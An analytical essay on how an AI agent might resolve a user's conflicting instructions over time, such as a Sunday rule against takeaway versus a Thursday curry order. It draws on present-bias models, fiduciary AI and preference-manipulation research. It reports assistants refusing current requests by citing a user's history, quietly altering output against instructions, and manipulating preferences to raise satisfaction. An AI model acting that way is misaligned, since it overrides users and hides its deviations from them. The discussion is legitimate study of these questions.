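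| Policy | Ordinary Thursday | Thursday with a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | −2 | +2 |
| Enforce the earlier one | 0 | 0 |
| Enforce it, except when she has a guest | 0 | +2 |

Obeying does better on average than enforcing if she has a guest on more than half of the nights when she asks, and otherwise enforcing does better. However, this comparison judges the results by her preferences on Sunday. By her preferences on the night, ordering is better whether or not she has a guest.

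An agent needs her permission to refuse her, and a general impression of her character isn't permission. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected 118 public reports of problems with AI assistants, including some in which an assistant used a person's history against a current request. When one user asked for a last image prompt, the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and declined to help. Yang distinguishes this from cases in which the user has authorised the assistant to preserve a lasting rule. The woman's request on Sunday gave the agent that authorisation, which complaints about her takeaway habit alone would not have done.

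How the agent refuses matters too. In an experiment with 360 people, Yang compared assistants that openly resisted an instruction with ones that quietly changed their output. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75 per cent of participants sent the letter, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Open resistance led fewer people to send anything, but what they did send matched the instruction. An agent that ordered a salad instead of the curry might therefore meet little protest, but it would be making a decision she had not handed over on either day.

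### Deciding what is good for her

The agent could instead ignore both instructions and apply the long-run criterion directly. It would then refuse the curry on an ordinary Thursday and order it for a guest, even if she had never mentioned guests. A rule that always follows the first or last instruction is less flexible. But the agent would need to know the 6, the 8 and the 10, and her past orders may not reveal them. If its estimates are wrong, it will overrule her based on its own opinion about how she should eat.

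The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, to act in another person's interests, with loyalty and care. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two interpretations of loyalty. The fiduciary follows directions under the obedience model and has more discretion under the best-interests model, which the paper adopts for AI. Its example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

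Benthall and Shekman suggest that when people's preferences are inconsistent over time, the fiduciary could correct the inconsistency by giving advice. An AI might estimate what a person finds rewarding by assuming one level of patience, then make recommendations that assume a higher level. On Thursday, the AI would tell the woman that she will probably think the curry wasn't worth it, then order it if she still wanted it.

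Advice is easier to justify than a refusal because she can ignore it, but it depends on the same guesswork. An agent that assumed she had no present bias would infer from her regular Thursday orders that the later cost was less than 6. It would then never advise against the curry, however much patience it assumed. Benthall and Shekman also cite an argument that a fiduciary may have a duty to be more patient than the client. Such a duty would go beyond correcting inconsistency, since a person can be both impatient and consistent.

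### Waiting, asking and agreeing exceptions

A pause is a small inconvenience and may be enough. If the agent holds the order until dinner no longer feels immediate, she will value the curry at −1 again and may drop it. In one experiment mentioned earlier, a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. But if she orders at nine at night, waiting a few hours amounts to refusing, because the restaurant will have closed. If the agent instead waits ten minutes and asks "Are you sure?", she may only learn to say yes.

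The agent could learn more by asking whether she would like a curry tomorrow as well. If she is only giving in to temptation, tomorrow's curry is worth −1 to her and she will say no. If she has reconsidered and now puts the later cost at 4, tonight's curry is worth 6 − 2 = +4 and tomorrow's is worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = +1, so she will say yes to both. But she might also say no to tomorrow's curry because she has a good reason that applies only tonight, such as a guest. And hunger can lead her to say yes to both even when she is giving in to temptation, because it affects plans as well as immediate choices, as the office workers in Amsterdam showed when they ordered snacks for the following week.

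Release terms agreed in advance would leave the agent with less to infer. On Sunday she might allow takeaways when she has guests, or one a fortnight for any reason, so the agent can apply her exceptions instead of inventing its own. Existing permission settings tend to be cruder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could tell an assistant to do something automatically, to ask first, or never to do it for the rest of the session. Those settings roughly match obeying, asking and enforcing, but none includes conditions for lifting a ban.

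Release terms are most likely to fail because she invents a guest or asks on Thursday to rewrite the terms. A waiting period for changes helps with rewriting, but its length should depend on how she discounts the future. In the beta–delta model, any wait that extends beyond the present period is long enough, because β doesn't affect choices between future dates. With hyperbolic discounting, the wait may need to be much longer. In the first example of a preference reversal, with k = 0.2, the person began to prefer the smaller reward five days before it was due. If the waiting period were three days, she could request a change four days ahead and get it in time.

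Terms she writes on Sunday also favour her Sunday view of what counts as a good excuse. The agent could ask her to review them on a Thursday evening, when she would probably want looser ones. She might accept a compromise, such as one takeaway a fortnight, on both days.

### Changing the route

All these policies apply only once the conflict has begun. An agent with several days' notice could also rearrange the choices that lead up to it. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) provides a way to work out the effects. It represents a project as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps, each requiring some amount of effort. At each point, a naive present-biased person finds the route to the goal that seems to take the least effort, counting the next step in full and multiplying the rest by β. She takes one step, then recalculates. If the effort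 of the easiest route seems to exceed β times the reward, she gives up.

In their main example, a student must complete two projects during a three-week course. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Finishing the course is worth 16, which feels like 8 because β = 0.5.

| Week | Her plan at that point | How the cost feels |
|---|---|---|
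| 1 | Nothing now, one project in each later week | 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5 |
| 2 | Nothing now, both projects next week | 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 |
| 3 | Both projects now | 9, so she drops out |

In week 2, doing one project right away would have felt like 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, slightly worse than waiting. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of that week, the deadline removes the point for waiting from the graph. The student then does one project that week, because 6 is less than 8, and the other the week after.

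The planner can use this method without knowing β exactly. Kleinberg and Oren prove that as β runs from 0 to 1, the number of different routes people take can't exceed the number of arrows. An agent could check each of those routes and look for a change that works for most of them.

Deleting the tempting option isn't always enough. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an engineer, Bob, is building a product, and his team lead, Alice, wants him to test it thoroughly. Bob also has β = 0.5, so his reward of 36 feels like 18. He prefers a shortcut with little testing, where the effort feels like 16. If Alice removes the shortcut, he switches to a simplified route that feels like 18 and still skips the thorough test. So she also adds a small step that takes 1 unit of effort and leads from partway along the simplified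 route to the thorough one. When Bob gets there, the thorough route feels like 11 and the simplified one like 12, so he takes the thorough route and finishes.

Belova and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, even when the graph is close to a simple branching tree. This means that no known method is fast in every case. They also give methods that are fast when the graph is tree-like and its routes have few different total costs. For an agent planning one person's week, the problem would often be small enough to solve.

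Bob's case shows why the mathematics can't justify the guidance. His final route takes 31 units of effort, which leaves him with a net gain of 5 after the reward. The shortcut would have taken 22 and left him with 14. At the start, the final route would have felt like 20.5 units of effort, so he would have refused it. Alice gets him to take it because he doesn't foresee his own next choice. She is pursuing her own goal rather than correcting a mistake in his, though she may have good reasons, since customers will rely on the product.

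The woman with the takeaway habit chose the goal herself, on Sunday. The agent could have groceries delivered on Wednesday and suggest that she cook extra that night. Suppose a meal waiting in the fridge would give her 4 units of pleasure on Thursday, with a later cost of 1. Because she gives later costs half weight, the meal is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to her that evening, while the curry is worth 2. She would eat the meal without anyone refusing her anything. This is the gentlest of the options, provided she knows what the agent is doing and why.

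### When the agent changes what she wants

So far, the agent has taken Alice's preferences as given, but an agent that talks to her every day can also change them. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

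Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI's actions can change. They compare eight standards an AI might use to judge its own behaviour. Five of them would apply to the takeaway case as follows.

| Whose preferences count | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
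| Hers at the end | The agent gains by persuading her to approve of whatever it did |
| Hers at the start | The agent holds her to Sunday's view even after she has good reason to drop it |
| Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set |

The first standard can reward manipulation, even though it looks the most respectful. In one of their examples, Bob loses 100 units of satisfaction the first time a system shows him conspiracy theories. This turns him into a believer, and he then gains 100 from each further showing. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment does best by converting him.

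Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule. The AI may do something only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. They acknowledge that this often leaves nothing for the AI to do. In the takeaway case, the rule also preserves whichever arrangement is in place when the AI first applies it. On Sunday there is no block, and the AI may not set one up because that would be worse than doing nothing according to her Thursday preferences. If the AI first applies the rule on Thursday, with the block already in place, it may not lift the block because that would be worse than doing nothing according to her Sunday preferences.

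In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and try to set limits on how. They describe preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The woman might want a curry, have a savings goal, think of herself as someone who cooks, and value her health. An AI should seek her well-being within five constraints:

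- It should not create much conflict between the layers.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The last constraint gives the most practical guidance here, favouring a block that she can change with some notice over a permanent one. The other constraints leave a lot unsettled. The conflict between her wants and her values would also disappear if she stopped caring about cooking, and Kanwal and Tran avoid this mainly by limiting influence and by favouring deeper commitments over passing wants. This would do little for someone like Cowen's Kant, whose deep commitments are the problem. Her endorsement depends on when she looks back, since she may approve at ten on Thursday night but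 not on Friday morning. Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparing the AI's influence with no intervention works badly for addiction, where leaving someone alone may protect the pattern that harms them.

### Do assistants lean towards Sunday or Thursday?

An assistant's own habits of judgement could affect which of a person's conflicting wishes it favours, whatever its official policy. Researchers have started to measure these habits by giving language models the same choices between money now and money later that they give to people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated a hyperbolic discount rate (k) below 0.005 per day for language models, against about 0.013 for people, so the models are more patient on this measure. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now, while at 0.005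 it is worth about $87.

That patience isn't reliable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which they asked to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the question set a deadline of between one and five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model still picked the larger one about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested did not choose to wait more often when waiting paid more.

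A model's preference between short-term and long-term answers is also easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced Qwen's preference to a group of its middle and upper layers. By adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one layer, they made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. Ordinary instructions can have a similar effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to focus on the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different kinds of people. A developer could therefore make an assistant favor a user's long-term plans or immediate wishes, and the user might not notice.

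A model's choices about money are only indirect evidence of how it would advise someone. *EconEvals* (2025) comes closer by telling the model that it is choosing for a user, but the choices are still between sums of money. An assistant could be patient in these tests and still give in to what a user wants in the moment. Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which Yang describes as giving too much weight to what the user is saying now.

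### What happens to her own rules

Ainslie's bargaining model raises a problem absent from the other models, because the woman's willpower depends on what she learns from her own choices. Suppose she faces the same temptation on each of the next ten Thursdays. As she sees it now, refusing tonight's curry leaves her 2 units worse off, and each later refusal is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 unit. If she expects either to refuse on all ten Thursdays or to give in on all ten, refusing tonight is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of refusing on all ten by more than 20 percentage points.

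An assistant can remove that reason in two opposite ways. If it readily agrees that tonight is special, because she has had a hard week or the restaurant has an offer, she can order without expecting the lapse to count. Next Thursday it will find another excuse. If instead it is certain to block every later order, then ordering tonight from her own phone won't lead to more orders. She is like Monterosso's smoker when the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Even if she never gets round the block, she learns little from ten Thursdays without a curry about what she would do without the agent. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the related concern that instant help may only shallowly meet a person's need to feel competent.

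The evidence on this is indirect. Smokers in the Philippines who had been offered a deposit contract were still more likely to be abstaining six months after it ended, so outside pressure doesn't always leave people less able to resist temptation once it stops. But the contract only made smoking expensive. Those who abstained still had to refuse each cigarette themselves and could learn from doing so, which a complete block wouldn't allow. The result may also not apply to eating, because nicotine cravings fade in a way that hunger doesn't.

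People loosen their own plans for changing a habit over time but expect to tighten them again very soon, according to *Not Now, Ask Later*, a study cited in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), which describes an AI assistant that works from people's stated intentions. This finding fits Ainslie's account of exceptions, but it doesn't show that the exceptions damaged anyone's confidence, since people may simply have found the strict settings annoying. A more direct test would be to randomly assign people a complete block, a penalty or a reminder, then take the tool away and see who keeps to their rule.

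If Ainslie is right, the agent might do best to leave the decision with her but remind her what it means for her rule. Before placing the order, it could mention that she has kept to the rule for six Thursdays. The same reminder could do harm after a lapse, because someone who has just broken a long run may give up on the rule altogether.
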